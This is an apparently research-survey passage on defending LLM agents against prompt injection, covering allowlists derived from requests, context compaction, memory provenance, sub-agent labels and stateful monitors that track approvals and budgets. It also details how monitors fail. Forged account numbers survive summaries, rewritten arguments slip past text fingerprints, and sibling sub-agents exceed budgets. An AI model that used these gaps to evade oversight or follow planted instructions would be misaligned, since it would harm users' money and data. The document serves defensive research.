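A monitor's labels, approvals and balances protect the office only while they last, and the software around an agent regularly rewrites or discards text. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list four places where an agent's state lives: the text the model currently sees, the full transcript, long-term memory, and the outside world of files and accounts. The agent can change its memory and files, and the harness can cut back the other two. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. A record kept anywhere else can get lost in several ways:

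| Event | What can get lost |
|---|---|
| A model replaces earlier conversation with a summary | The owner's rules, and which words were the owner's |
| A program condenses conversations into long-term memory | Who made each claim |
| The harness returns the agent to an earlier point | Approvals used and money spent since then |
| A sub-agent reports back | The labels on what it read |

### Lists derived from the user's request

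The first of these losses matters most for monitors that write a new allowlist from the user's request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the request into rules about tool names and arguments, and an ordinary program checks every call against them. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first allowlist permits only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient.

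If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that list *P* allows, the program adopts a new list *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver for logical formulas checks this condition, and any other change needs approval. A planted instruction may fool the model into proposing `send_email`, but it can't add the tool silently. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. The list still can't count payments.

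Progent's own integrations derive the first list once per session. Fei, Fei and colleagues tested this in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), using AgentDojo sessions with two tasks and no attacks. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions (12%) with a list frozen at the first request, and in 41 of 60 (68%) with a new list for each request. But to derive a list for each request, the monitor must identify the user's words every time.

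### A summary in the user's place

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches the limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. Claude Code inserts the summary as a user message, as does Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it compacts locally. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, and the summary became the latest user message every time. Progent reads the request from the latest user message, so after a compaction it bases its next list on a model's summary of the conversation, including anything the summary repeats from strangers' documents.

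When GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 for an undefended agent. Newer models did better against planted instructions, marking them as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely marked false data.

Fei and colleagues showed the difference with a rent payment. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as fact and contains no instructions. After the session is compacted, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The list derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), because the summary recorded the two accounts side by side. The share was 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote the list instead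 of GPT-4o. Lists derived from the user's own messages never allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

An agent that acted on the summary and was restricted by a list derived from it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs. Deriving the list from only the user's last message would not solve the problem, because "pay this month's rent" does not specify an account, and the resulting list did not restrict the recipient in any session.

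### What text alone can't reveal

Fei and colleagues prove that some of these errors are unavoidable for any authorizer that sees text without knowing who wrote it. Let *p* be the probability that it allows a payment to the account in a notice. Then

*p*(genuine notice) − *p*(forged notice) ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how well anyone could tell genuine notices from forged ones by reading them. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The authorizer's answer depends only on the text, so its answers can't differ between the two sources by more than the texts do.

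If an attacker copies the landlord's format and picks a plausible account number, *d* is 0. An authorizer that accepts 90% of genuine notices will also accept 90% of forgeries. A better prompt or a stronger model doesn't help, because the authorizer still reads the same text. Planted instructions are easier to catch because a landlord's notice doesn't normally tell an AI agent to send money.

### Carrying the user's words across

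The remedy is to record who wrote each message when it arrives. Fei and colleagues let the agent go on reading the summary but give the program that writes the list only the user's messages. Their gate works in three steps:

1. When a user's message arrives, the harness computes a tag for it with a secret key that the agent can't read. The tag covers the text, the session and the message's number.
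2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the user's messages word for word and computes another tag for the whole ordered list.
3. Before anyone derives a new allowlist, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If a check fails, the new allowlist is empty and the agent may call no tools.

The individual tags prevent an attacker from inserting a forged message. The tag for the whole list prevents the attacker from replacing a later message with a second copy of an old "pay the supplier". The count prevents the attacker from dropping the user's last message, such as one that cancels the payment.

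They re-ran 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes. The table gives the number of episodes with each result.

| List derived from | Agent reads | List names the attacker | Attack completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Last message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| User's verified messages | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
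| User's verified messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| User's verified messages | User's messages only | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Original request, no compaction | Full transcript | 1 | 2 | 27 |

The one attack that got past the gate had also succeeded without compaction. In the cases where the gate's lists still allowed the attacker's payment, the user's request had not specified the recipient.

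In 608 trials of eight attacks on the gate itself, no attacker's message got through. A simpler filter, modelled on one in OpenAI's Codex, passes every user message except those marked as summaries. It did as well as the gate within a single process, but it accepted replayed messages once the record had passed through a file the agent could write to. If the harness keeps the user's messages in a store the agent can't write to, the tags are unnecessary.

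The tests used replayed sessions, and nobody has yet built the gate into a commercial agent. The gate protects only what the user states, so if the user says "pay the account in the notice", the bound applies again until someone verifies where the notice came from.

### Rules that vanish with the conversation

Compaction can also erase a limit the owner has stated only in conversation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, let each session grow until it compacted, and then made a request that broke the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of runs, and the rate for the spending limit rose by 43 percentage points. In a closer analysis of five of the models, violations occurred in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where it had kept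 it.

Chen asked for very short summaries, so the 30% is a high estimate for settings that allow longer ones. In a separate test, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the allowed length shrank from 300 words to 15. The harness preserves the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so rules placed there did not decay. Reinserting the exact rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero.

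Ordinary test scores may not show the loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models with million-token contexts performed about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Reinserting a budget rule doesn't give the model the amount the firm has spent. A balance in the monitor's store stays correct whatever the summary leaves out.

### Long-term memory

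Many agents keep notes from one session for use in the next. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of a run, so its label checks don't cover these notes. A stranger's claim saved in the notes could then return in a later session with no sign of its origin. Sometimes it returns as if the user had written it, since Claude Code, for example, loads a project's instruction file as a user message, and the agent can edit that file.

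Memory software loses this information even when nobody attacks it. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source with no authority over the later task, such as a third-party report. Both might become the note "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement should permit a change to the user's profile. They tried seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had. The remaining combination saved none of the claims from sources without that authority.

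They then gave agents the notes and a task that depended on them. When the notes didn't mention the source, agents acted on unauthorized claims in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the note's text reduced this only to 40.5%, while a separate, correct authority label reduced it to 5.8%. Giving every note the lowest authority found in its conversation also stopped most unauthorized actions, but it stopped nearly all the legitimate ones. *AgentKernel* (2026) avoids this form of label creep by labelling each memory item separately.

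In a complete test, where a model predicted the labels, unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to none and the agent completed as many tasks as before. But the labels in these tests only informed the model, and GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33.1% of unauthorized claims that had correct labels. A monitor should therefore check the label itself.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) enforces the distinction by hiding untrusted memory from the agent, much as FIDES hides tool results in variables. In its example, an agent searches the web for a user's dentist, and one result contains a planted instruction to forward the user's files. The harness stores the page as untrusted and gives the agent only a reference to it. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a relative. A separate model with no tools searches the stored text, and the agent puts the reference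 it receives into the body of the email. Before the email goes out, the program shows the user the exact text behind the reference. The user can accept the text if it is a phone number or reject it if it is the planted instruction. An accepted value becomes a trusted copy that the agent may use with that tool.

Jiang and colleagues proved the core guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also ran Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text lies dormant in memory until a later session. When language models made the decisions in place of users, no attack succeeded on any of the four main agent models, but the approvers wrongly refused 8% to 32% of harmless requests. When the program accepted everything, attacks succeeded in at most 10% of cases, so hiding the text probably accounts for much of the protection.

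PerMIT's confirmations are reusable, so the assistant could repeat an accepted $240 payment without asking again. The office would still need to keep its record of used approvals and its balance from one session to the next.

### Replies from sub-agents

A sub-agent receives the owner's wishes through the assistant. In the 78 sub-agent transcripts that Fei and colleagues examined, Claude Code delivered the assistant's instructions as a user message. An authorizer that derived the sub-agent's list from that message would treat the assistant's words as the owner's, and a hijacked assistant could request any tool. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness check that a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's.

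A sub-agent's labels also have to return with its answer. Suppose a sub-agent reads a stranger's mail and reports that a supplier has changed its account. If the assistant receives only the text, its session label stays clean, so the program that delivers the reply must join the sub-agent's label to the assistant's. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with messages between agents and doesn't let a model's explanation remove one, so a sub-agent can't clear the label by saying the mail was harmless.

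In a test in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent passed an untrusted instruction to another. The monitor blocked the second agent's critical call when the message had gone through the monitor, but it could not protect against messages sent another way. If sub-agents share a folder, the monitor also has to label the files in it. The store also has to identify the session each call belongs to, because a sub-agent that could choose its own session identifier could start again with a clean label and a full budget.

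### Returning to an earlier point

After an error, a harness may return an agent to an earlier point in its session. It must not roll back the budget balance or the record of used approvals. It can roll back the session label only if the model retains nothing it read after that point.

Text that a harness has discarded from a conversation can still affect a model's decisions. Model servers keep intermediate calculations, called the KV cache, so that they needn't process the same text twice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open models in which a server kept this cache after the harness had discarded part of a conversation. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover calculations changed a protected decision, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Before a harness lowers the label, it should confirm that the server has cleared its cache.

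Shah and Kathrotia built a program that records what crosses each boundary, including labels, approval counts and cache identifiers, and tested it on 240 scripted runs. Half contained a fault, such as an approval reused after a rollback or a sub-agent that broke its label or permission rules. The full record detected 98.3% of the faults, while a log of tool calls alone detected 16.7%. Neither produced false alarms. The comparison favours their program because they chose faults it was designed to record. Still, a log of tool calls is weak at detecting reused approvals, because a repeated call looks the same whether or not its approval has already been used.

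## Checking taint, approvals and budgets in one decision

Before each call, the monitor has to check the labels, approvals and balances together. If separate monitors checked them, one could mark the owner's approval of the $240 payment as used before another refused the payment for lack of money. The owner would then have to approve the payment again later.

### The state and the decision

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a monitor as an initial state, a function that decides on each request, and a function that updates the state. For the office, the state is a triple:

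*S* = (*L*, *O*, *B*)

*L* contains the session label and the labels of stored values. *O* is the set of open approvals, each for one exact call. *B* contains the balances. A session starts with the label (public, {}, trusted), no open approvals and $500.

When the assistant proposes a call, the monitor does the following:

1. Look up the call in the static list, and refuse it if no entry covers it.
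2. Compare the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's rule, and refuse the call if they break it.
3. Refuse the call if it costs more than the balance.
4. If the list's answer is ask, look in *O* for an approval of this exact call. If there is none, ask the owner and stop.
5. Remove the approval from *O*, subtract the cost from *B*, and start the call.
6. When the result arrives, join its label to *L* before the model reads it.

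Steps 2 to 5 must run as one indivisible step to avoid the races described earlier. If the monitor refuses the call or stops to ask the owner, the state stays as it was, so a refused payment uses up neither the approval nor the money. The monitor asks the owner last so that it doesn't ask about a payment it would refuse anyway. If the owner says yes, the monitor adds the approval to *O* and starts again at step 1, since the labels or the balance may have changed in the meantime.

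The table follows one session. The assistant takes every account from the supplier directory, whose answers the owner has declared trusted.

| Proposed call | Answer | Session label afterwards | Open approvals | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | public, trusted | none | $500 |
| Read a supplier's mail | allow | public, untrusted | none | $500 |
| Pay the $240 invoice | ask, and the owner approves | public, untrusted | one, for this payment | $500 |
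| Pay the $240 invoice | allow | public, untrusted | none | $260 |
| Pay a $180 bill | allow | public, untrusted | none | $80 |
| Pay a second $180 bill | refuse, balance too low | public, untrusted | none | $80 |
| Read the financial report | allow | private, untrusted | none | $80 |
| Mail the raw report to an outsider | refuse, label breaks the rule | private, untrusted | none | $80 |

Only the low balance stops the second $180 bill, since it needs no approval and goes to a trusted account. Mailing the report costs nothing and needs no approval, so only the label stops it. The owner's static list would have allowed both calls. If the assistant had retried the $240 payment immediately, the remaining $260 would have covered it, and the monitor would have stopped only because the approval was missing.

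### An approval leaves the taint in place

Suppose the owner does want the raw report to go to an outside auditor. Designers disagree about whether the owner's approval should be enough to send it. In Agenra, built by Shivakumar and colleagues, an approval adds a condition and never removes one, so approving the raw report doesn't override the rule that only public data may leave. Zhang and colleagues made the same choice in AGATE, where permission to use a tool doesn't exempt a call from the checks on its data. In RTBAS, by contrast, the user's confirmation lets through a call that would otherwise have been blocked because of its labels.

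One record can support both designs if each approval specifies which rules it waives, as the endorsement certificates of Fan and colleagues do. The approval of the $240 payment waives nothing. An approval for the auditor's mail could waive the outside-mail rule for that recipient and that text, and step 2 would check for such a waiver before refusing. The session label stays private and untrusted, because the stranger's words are still in the model's context and may influence what it proposes next. The next mail therefore goes through the same check.

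An approval should not waive the budget. If the owner wants to pay the second $180 bill, adding money to *B* is cleaner, because the new limit then applies to every later payment and appears in the record.

Tying an approval to one exact call also prevents other calls from using it up. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a monitor in which the user's approval instead covers the next call to the mail tool, whatever it contains, so an attacker's email can use it up.

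A balance has no such protection, because it limits the number of calls but not which calls are made. In one of the paper's examples, a planted call uses up the budget before the reply the user wanted, so the monitor refuses that reply. In the office, a stranger might persuade the assistant to pay a genuine $180 bill early, leaving too little for one due today. The payment breaks none of the three rules, so the owner would have to reserve money for urgent bills in advance.

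### What a sub-agent receives and returns

The three parts of the state behave differently when the assistant starts a sub-agent:

| Part of the state | When the sub-agent starts | When it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | It gets a copy of the assistant's label | The assistant's label takes on the label of the answer |
| Open approvals | They stay with the assistant | None come back |
| Balance | The assistant hands over a share | Unspent money comes back |

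If the assistant has read a stranger's mail, the instructions it writes for a sub-agent may reflect that mail, so the sub-agent has to start with the same taint. Approvals and money would multiply if the monitor copied them too. APPA (Kravchenko et al.) cancels pending approvals in both directions when an agent starts a copy of itself, so the copy can't use a permission the owner gave the original. A sub-agent that has to make the approved payment needs its own approval, or the monitor has to transfer the assistant's single-use approval to it, as CapLease does.

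The assistant takes on the sub-agent's taint only when it reads the answer. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a library function that runs a task in isolation, where the label can rise without changing the label of the surrounding program. The function returns a sealed value with its own label. The isolated sub-agent can call tools because the monitor checks each call against the sub-agent's raised label. Willison's Dual LLM pattern forbids such calls.

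Delegated authority can also limit which data a sub-agent handles. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a trusted program turns the user's request into a grant that covers a purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and the depth of further delegation. Each handover can narrow these limits but not widen them. If the grant for a bill-paying sub-agent leaves out private data, the sub-agent can't read the financial report, and the sub-agent's label stays public. The grant doesn't specify an amount of money, so the office would still need the balance.

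### What a failed call costs

If the bank rejects the $240 payment, Agenra's rule leaves the approval used, and the attempt still counts against the quota, because the monitor counts attempts and never reverses the count. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives each permission two counters, one for free uses and one for held uses. The monitor moves a use from free to held before the call, removes it if the call succeeds, and returns it to free if there is proof that the call didn't run. Without proof either way, the use stays held. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar rule for computing resources, except that when the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, the full reserved amount counts as used.

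For payments, the ToolFence rule fits the office better, since a rejected payment shouldn't reduce the firm's budget. It matches the quarantine that Zhu and Wang use for money. Agenra's rule is simpler and still safe, but the owner has to approve again after every failure. Neither rule should undo taint when a payment fails, because the model reads the error message, and a message from an untrusted service makes the session untrusted.

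### Agenra's records

Agenra is a policy language with a monitor. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the monitor's core functions in Lean and partly verified them there. The application's developer writes the rules before the agent starts. In the earlier example of mailing Alice the public fields of a private report, the agent may send only one mail, and the monitor uses several records together to enforce the rules.

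The first is the label of every stored value, which combines secrecy, categories and trust as described earlier. The agent names stored results in its calls instead of copying their text, and the program substitutes their contents. This identifies which call produced each argument, whereas the monitor of Fan and colleagues has to infer it. This approach probably suits tasks that pass existing values between tools better than tasks in which the agent writes much of the text itself.

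An origin rule requires a particular argument to come from a specific tool. For example, under the earlier requirement that the body of Alice's mail come from the tool Sanitize, identical text from another tool doesn't qualify.

The policy can require an address to come from a designated lookup. It contains an empty slot called `target`, which only the directory lookup for Alice can fill, and the agent can't send anything until the slot is filled. If a later lookup returns the same address, nothing changes, but if it returns a different one, the slot becomes invalid for the rest of the task. The office could treat supplier accounts the same way. Someone who altered the directory after the first lookup could then stop a payment but not redirect it. If the entry was already wrong at the first lookup, the monitor would accept it.

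Quotas limit how often the agent may act. Every action must fit within both the user's permissions and a separate ceiling that the application sets, and each has its own counters. If the user allows two emails and the application allows one, the monitor refuses the second. An email with two recipients uses two units, even if both addresses are the same. The monitor first reserves the units on both sides, and if either side has too few left, the monitor deducts nothing from either.

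Agenra's quotas count actions, not dollars, and each applies to one permission, so a quota isn't a total over the whole list, as Shivakumar and colleagues point out. A policy can also restrict an argument to a range, so the owner could allow two payments of up to $250 each, which keeps the total within $500. But this policy would refuse a single payment of $300 and a third payment of $20. The office's budget rule needs a balance, which could be added alongside the quotas.

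Finally, a reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call. The permit records the operation, the arguments and the identity of each stored value. It no longer matches if the agent edits the summary after approval, or if the agent produces the summary again word for word, because the new copy is a different stored value. As in AGATE, the monitor uses up the permit only after every other check has passed.

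Shivakumar and colleagues used live agents to compare Agenra with no protection and with a monitor they had hand-written for the task. Without protection, an agent running on the Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 attacked runs, and one running on Hermes did so in 1 of 20. With either monitor, neither agent sent it in any run. The Qwen agent completed 5 of the 20 tasks and the Hermes agent 10, with or without a monitor, so the attacks caused the lost work. The researchers ran these trials before adding origin rules. Because the hand-written monitor protected just as well, the argument for Agenra depends on what happens when somebody changes the policy.

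### Widening a permission can break a task

In the earlier file-deletion example, widening one permission broke one task and allowed another that was forbidden. The original policy allows one deletion of B and then one of A, and the monitor counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. The table compares that change with another way of loosening the policy.

| Sequence | Original policy | First permission widened to A or B | Second permission for A added at the end |
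|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | allowed | refused at B | allowed |
| Delete B, then A | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Delete A twice (forbidden) | refused | allowed | allowed |

Testing the widened policy by deleting B and then A would not reveal the problem. Testing each deletion separately would not reveal it either, because the policy still permits both.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use up can't solve this in general. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each works once. The agent deletes A. If the monitor uses up the first permission, it must refuse a later deletion of B, and if it uses up the second, it must refuse C. It has no way to predict which deletion the agent will need. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to Barth and Mitchell, who proved it for digital-rights licences. Approvals for exact calls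 avoid this problem because two of them can match the same call only if they are interchangeable.

Agenra therefore includes a checker that compares an old policy with a new one. It looks for a matching between their counters such that whenever the old policy allows an action, the new one does too, and the counters still match afterwards. If such a matching exists, the new policy allows every sequence of actions that the old one did, however long. Raising a quota, adding a permission at the end, and swapping two neighbouring permissions that never apply to the same action always pass. For other changes, a program proposes a matching and Lean verifies it.

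The researchers wrote 51 policy changes to test the checker, including all 24 orderings of a policy with four permissions. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 changes kept all the old workflows and 30 broke at least one. The checker certified exactly those 21, and it needed the proposed matchings for only five changes. Each check took about a tenth of a second.

Because the researchers wrote the changes themselves, the perfect score doesn't show how often the checker would succeed in practice. The checker also certified a real change by the developers of Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, which raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. Comparing Dyad with Agenra's model also showed that only Dyad refunds failed messages.

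A certificate shows that old work still succeeds, but not that the new policy is safe. Adding a second permission for A passes the check, although it lets the agent delete A twice. In the report task, raising the mail limit from one to two also passes, and the agent can then send a second mail if a reviewer approves it. Agenra separately searches for forbidden sequences, but the number of cases grows quickly with their length. For the report task with six tools, searching sequences of up to six events took less than a second, while searching up to eight took about two and a half minutes.

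### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga's monitor, whose record of past action types came up earlier, is part of a design for teams of agents called the Agentic Principal Chain. A principal is anyone who holds authority, so the chain might run from the owner to the assistant to a sub-agent. The monitor keeps a signed record of what each principal may do, and allows a call only if it passes six checks:

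1. **Identity.** The caller is a verified member of the chain.
2. **Scope.** The type of action, the resource and the class of data are within the caller's authority. The action doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier ones, and it fits within the budget ceilings.
3. **Context.** The call belongs to this task, policy version and set of arguments.
4. **Approval.** If the action's score for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity exceeds a threshold, the caller holds a single-use approval for this exact action.
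5. **Evidence.** The audit log is reachable. Otherwise the monitor refuses the call.
6. **Intent.** The action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

At each handover, the monitor combines the parent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role. A scope consists of resources *R*, action types *A*, data classes *D* and forbidden combinations *X*:

(*R*₁, *A*₁, *D*₁, *X*₁) ⊓ (*R*₂, *A*₂, *D*₂, *X*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

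The sub-agent keeps only the permissions that both the assistant and the assigned role allow, but it inherits every prohibition from either. For example, if the assistant may read mail, send mail and pay, and the bill payer role allows reading files and paying, the sub-agent may only pay.

The declared task can cancel a forbidden pair. If the owner declares that the assistant should read and answer mail, the monitor may drop the ban on reading and then sending for that session, because the task requires both. The office assistant would then lose protection in the sessions where it needs it. Bans on longer sequences, such as reading, then writing a file, then sending the file, still apply whatever the task.

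Muruaga tested the design on AgentDojo by having the test program insert the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, so the test didn't rely on a model falling for the attacks. Across 609 combinations of user task and attack, the success rate of attempts to send out data or money fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to 0% in all four. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment.

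Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 12 created calendar events in tasks that also required a write action. The monitor checked only the type of action, so it couldn't distinguish the attacker's event from the user's. Four others deleted files and succeeded because nobody had listed reading followed by deleting as a forbidden pair. The attacks always inserted the call at the same point and didn't change after a refusal, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often.

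Muruaga separately measured how the monitor affected task completion, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of task and attack. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the monitor refused every call that lacked an approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those calls. In banking, the setting closest to the office's bill payments, it fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

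### Does narrowing limit what siblings spend together?

Muruaga also proves that a sub-agent's blast radius is always contained in its parent's. Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1 for how much harm a mistake there could do. In the paper's illustration, a user's calendar entry scores 0.14 and a production database 0.88. Each principal has a ceiling and a running record of how much of it has been used. A principal's blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose scores are no higher than what remains of its ceiling.

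In the proof, the sub-agent's scope is no larger than its parent's, and its ceiling is no higher. Its counted consumption is at least as high as the parent's, because it inherits that amount as a minimum. So the sub-agent has no more budget left than its parent.

The office's three $180 payments satisfy this condition. If the assistant and its sub-agents each have a $500 ceiling, each sub-agent has $320 left after paying, which is less than the assistant's $500, but the firm has spent $540. Muruaga's default setting cuts the ceiling by 30% at each handover, but the remaining $350 is enough for each sub-agent to pay its bill, so the firm still spends $540.

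The theorem therefore limits spending along each chain, not across the whole family of agents. A chain runs from the owner down to one agent, so it never contains two siblings. The inherited minimum makes a parent's spending count against its sub-agents, but the proof does not require a sub-agent's spending to count against its parent. If it did, the first sub-agent's payment would raise the parent's figure, the siblings would inherit the higher figure, and the monitor would refuse the third payment.

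One counter shared by the whole session would limit the total, and an implementation of the design may well keep one. But the theorem holds with or without the counter, so it can't guarantee that limit. Muruaga's 99 test scenarios all gave the expected result and covered chains of two to eight handovers. Their listed subjects include exhausted budgets but not siblings drawing on the same budget.

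*Agent libOS* describes the missing rule. Its runtime charges each use of a resource to the process that acts and to all its ancestors. In the office example, the first payment brings the assistant's total to $180 and the second brings it to $360. The third would bring it to $540, so the monitor refuses it, although the third sub-agent has spent nothing. The rule works at any depth, because a helper's payment also counts against the sub-agent that started it. *Agent libOS* applies the rule to computing resources such as tool calls, data traffic and processor time, but it would work the same way for dollars.

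### What AgentCap, ToolFence and AGATE remember

Other systems also combine several limits in one monitor but keep different records. The table compares them with Agenra and the Agentic Principal Chain.

| System | Record of data | Record of permissions | Record of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenra | Label and producer of every stored value | Permits for exact calls, used and unused | Uses of each permission, on the user's and the application's side |
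| Agentic Principal Chain | Types of action taken so far, in order | Scope of each principal, single-use approvals | Consumption against six ceilings |
| AgentCap | Values from trusted and untrusted sources | Short-lived signed tokens, a trust score for each agent | Calls left on each token |
| ToolFence | Results of earlier calls, with their sources | Permissions tied to exact values, and the current stage of the task | Free and held uses of each permission |
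| AGATE | Fingerprints of text and paths the agent has read | Grants for exact calls or groups of tools | Uses and amounts for each grant |

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new signed token for each approved request. The token names the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and expires quickly, after 30 seconds in the banking example. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to 0% with GPT-5.4. Task completion without attacks also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Each figure comes from a single run.

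When one agent delegates a token to another, the child token may have no more calls left than the parent token. This rule, like Muruaga's theorem, compares each child only with its parent. Several child tokens can therefore make more calls together than the parent had left, unless the gateway also deducts calls from the parent's budget.

AgentCap also changes its state when it refuses a call. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, which is multiplied by 0.7 after every refusal or suspicious result. After three of these, the score is 0.274, and the monitor withdraws all the agent's permissions. This stops an attacker from probing for gaps, but an attacker could also shut the assistant down for everyone by planting an instruction that provokes three refused calls.

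Combining many rules can also make a permitted action impossible. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a customer service policy in which one rule required an agent to have another permission before deleting a customer, and a second rule forbade holding both permissions, so no agent could delete a customer. Their analysis program found this conflict before any agent ran, and a similar one in the banking policy.

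In ToolFence, a language model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions turns the request into permissions. A request to pay $100 to a named recipient becomes permission for one $100 payment to that recipient. Data the agent reads later can supply values that a permission calls for, but it can't create a permission. If the agent needs a step that the original permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews the request and may add a permission, so a mistake by that model can widen the agent's authority.

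Li and colleagues measured how much each part of the record contributes. They collected calls that an agent had proposed in AgentDojo's banking tasks, added some that came at the wrong stage or repeated a completed action, and checked how many unauthorized calls got through:

| What the monitor checks | Unauthorized calls allowed |
|---|---|
| Tool | 89.3% |
| Tool and source of the arguments | 84.5% |
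| Tool, source and stage of the task | 45.2% |
| Tool, source, stage and remaining uses | 6.0% |

The monitor allowed every legitimate call in all four versions. The drops show that no check catches the calls the others are meant to stop. Their sizes depend on how many wrong-stage and repeated calls the researchers added, so they don't show which check matters most in ordinary use. The calls that still got through all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

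In the full AgentDojo test with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to 0%. It did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over many search results, emails and files. There, 29.4% of attacks succeeded with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewer approves an overly broad permission.

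AGATE comes closest to keeping a balance, because a grant can limit the total spent under it. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separate grants do not share a budget.

AGATE also tracks data differently from the label systems, by storing fingerprints of 12-character passages that the agent has read and looking for them in outgoing calls. In one test, a forged note claimed that the user had already authorized the permanent deletion of a mailbox. AGATE blocked the first attempt because the call contained text from the note. The agent then rewrote the arguments, and the deletion request went through to a simulated tool. A session label would still have marked the rewritten call as untrusted. Text matching also blocked calls in 6 of 11 harmless file tasks, mostly because the tasks involved copying text between files.

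## What shipped policy engines can express

Most of the monitors described so far are research prototypes, but a few products now keep a record of earlier calls. The most complete is from AWS and uses the Dogwood language. AWS released Dogwood in August 2026, and customers can use it in the same AgentCore gateway that checks Cedar rules. AWS calls rules that refer to earlier calls temporal policies.

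### Operators over past events

Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and a "forbid" still overrides any "permit". Dogwood adds a clause called `when temporal`. According to InfoQ, the interpreter evaluates this clause against the event history, adds the result to the request's context, and passes the request to Cedar for a decision. Cedar itself stays stateless. This is the same fix as passing the running total in with the request, except that the gateway keeps the record, so a hijacked agent can't misreport it.

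The record consists of the request, response and error events described earlier. Each event contains the call's inputs and the identity of the caller, and a response also contains the tool's outputs. Four operators test these events:

| Operator | What it tests | Use in the office |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly within` | A matching event happened within the window | The assistant looked up this supplier in the last hour |
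| `since within` | A condition has held ever since some event within the window | No payment has completed since the owner's approval |
| `count` | The number of matching events | How many payments the assistant has made today |
| `sum` | The total of one input over matching events | How many dollars it has paid today |

No window can be longer than 24 hours.

### The share-sale rule

AWS introduces the language with a rule for an agent that sells shares. The agent must first call an approval tool, and the rule then permits the matching sale:

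| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit (principal, action == …"SellShares", resource)` | Any caller may sell shares through this gateway, provided the condition below holds |
| `when temporal { … }` | The condition concerns the session's history |
| `formerly within 1h` | In the past hour there was |
| `"ApproveSale"::response` | a successful call to the approval tool |
| `eventResource: resource` | through the same gateway |
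| `input.stock: context.input.stock` | for the stock that the agent now wants to sell |
| `input.shares: context.input.shares` | and the same number of shares, |
| `output.approved: true` | and the tool answered yes |

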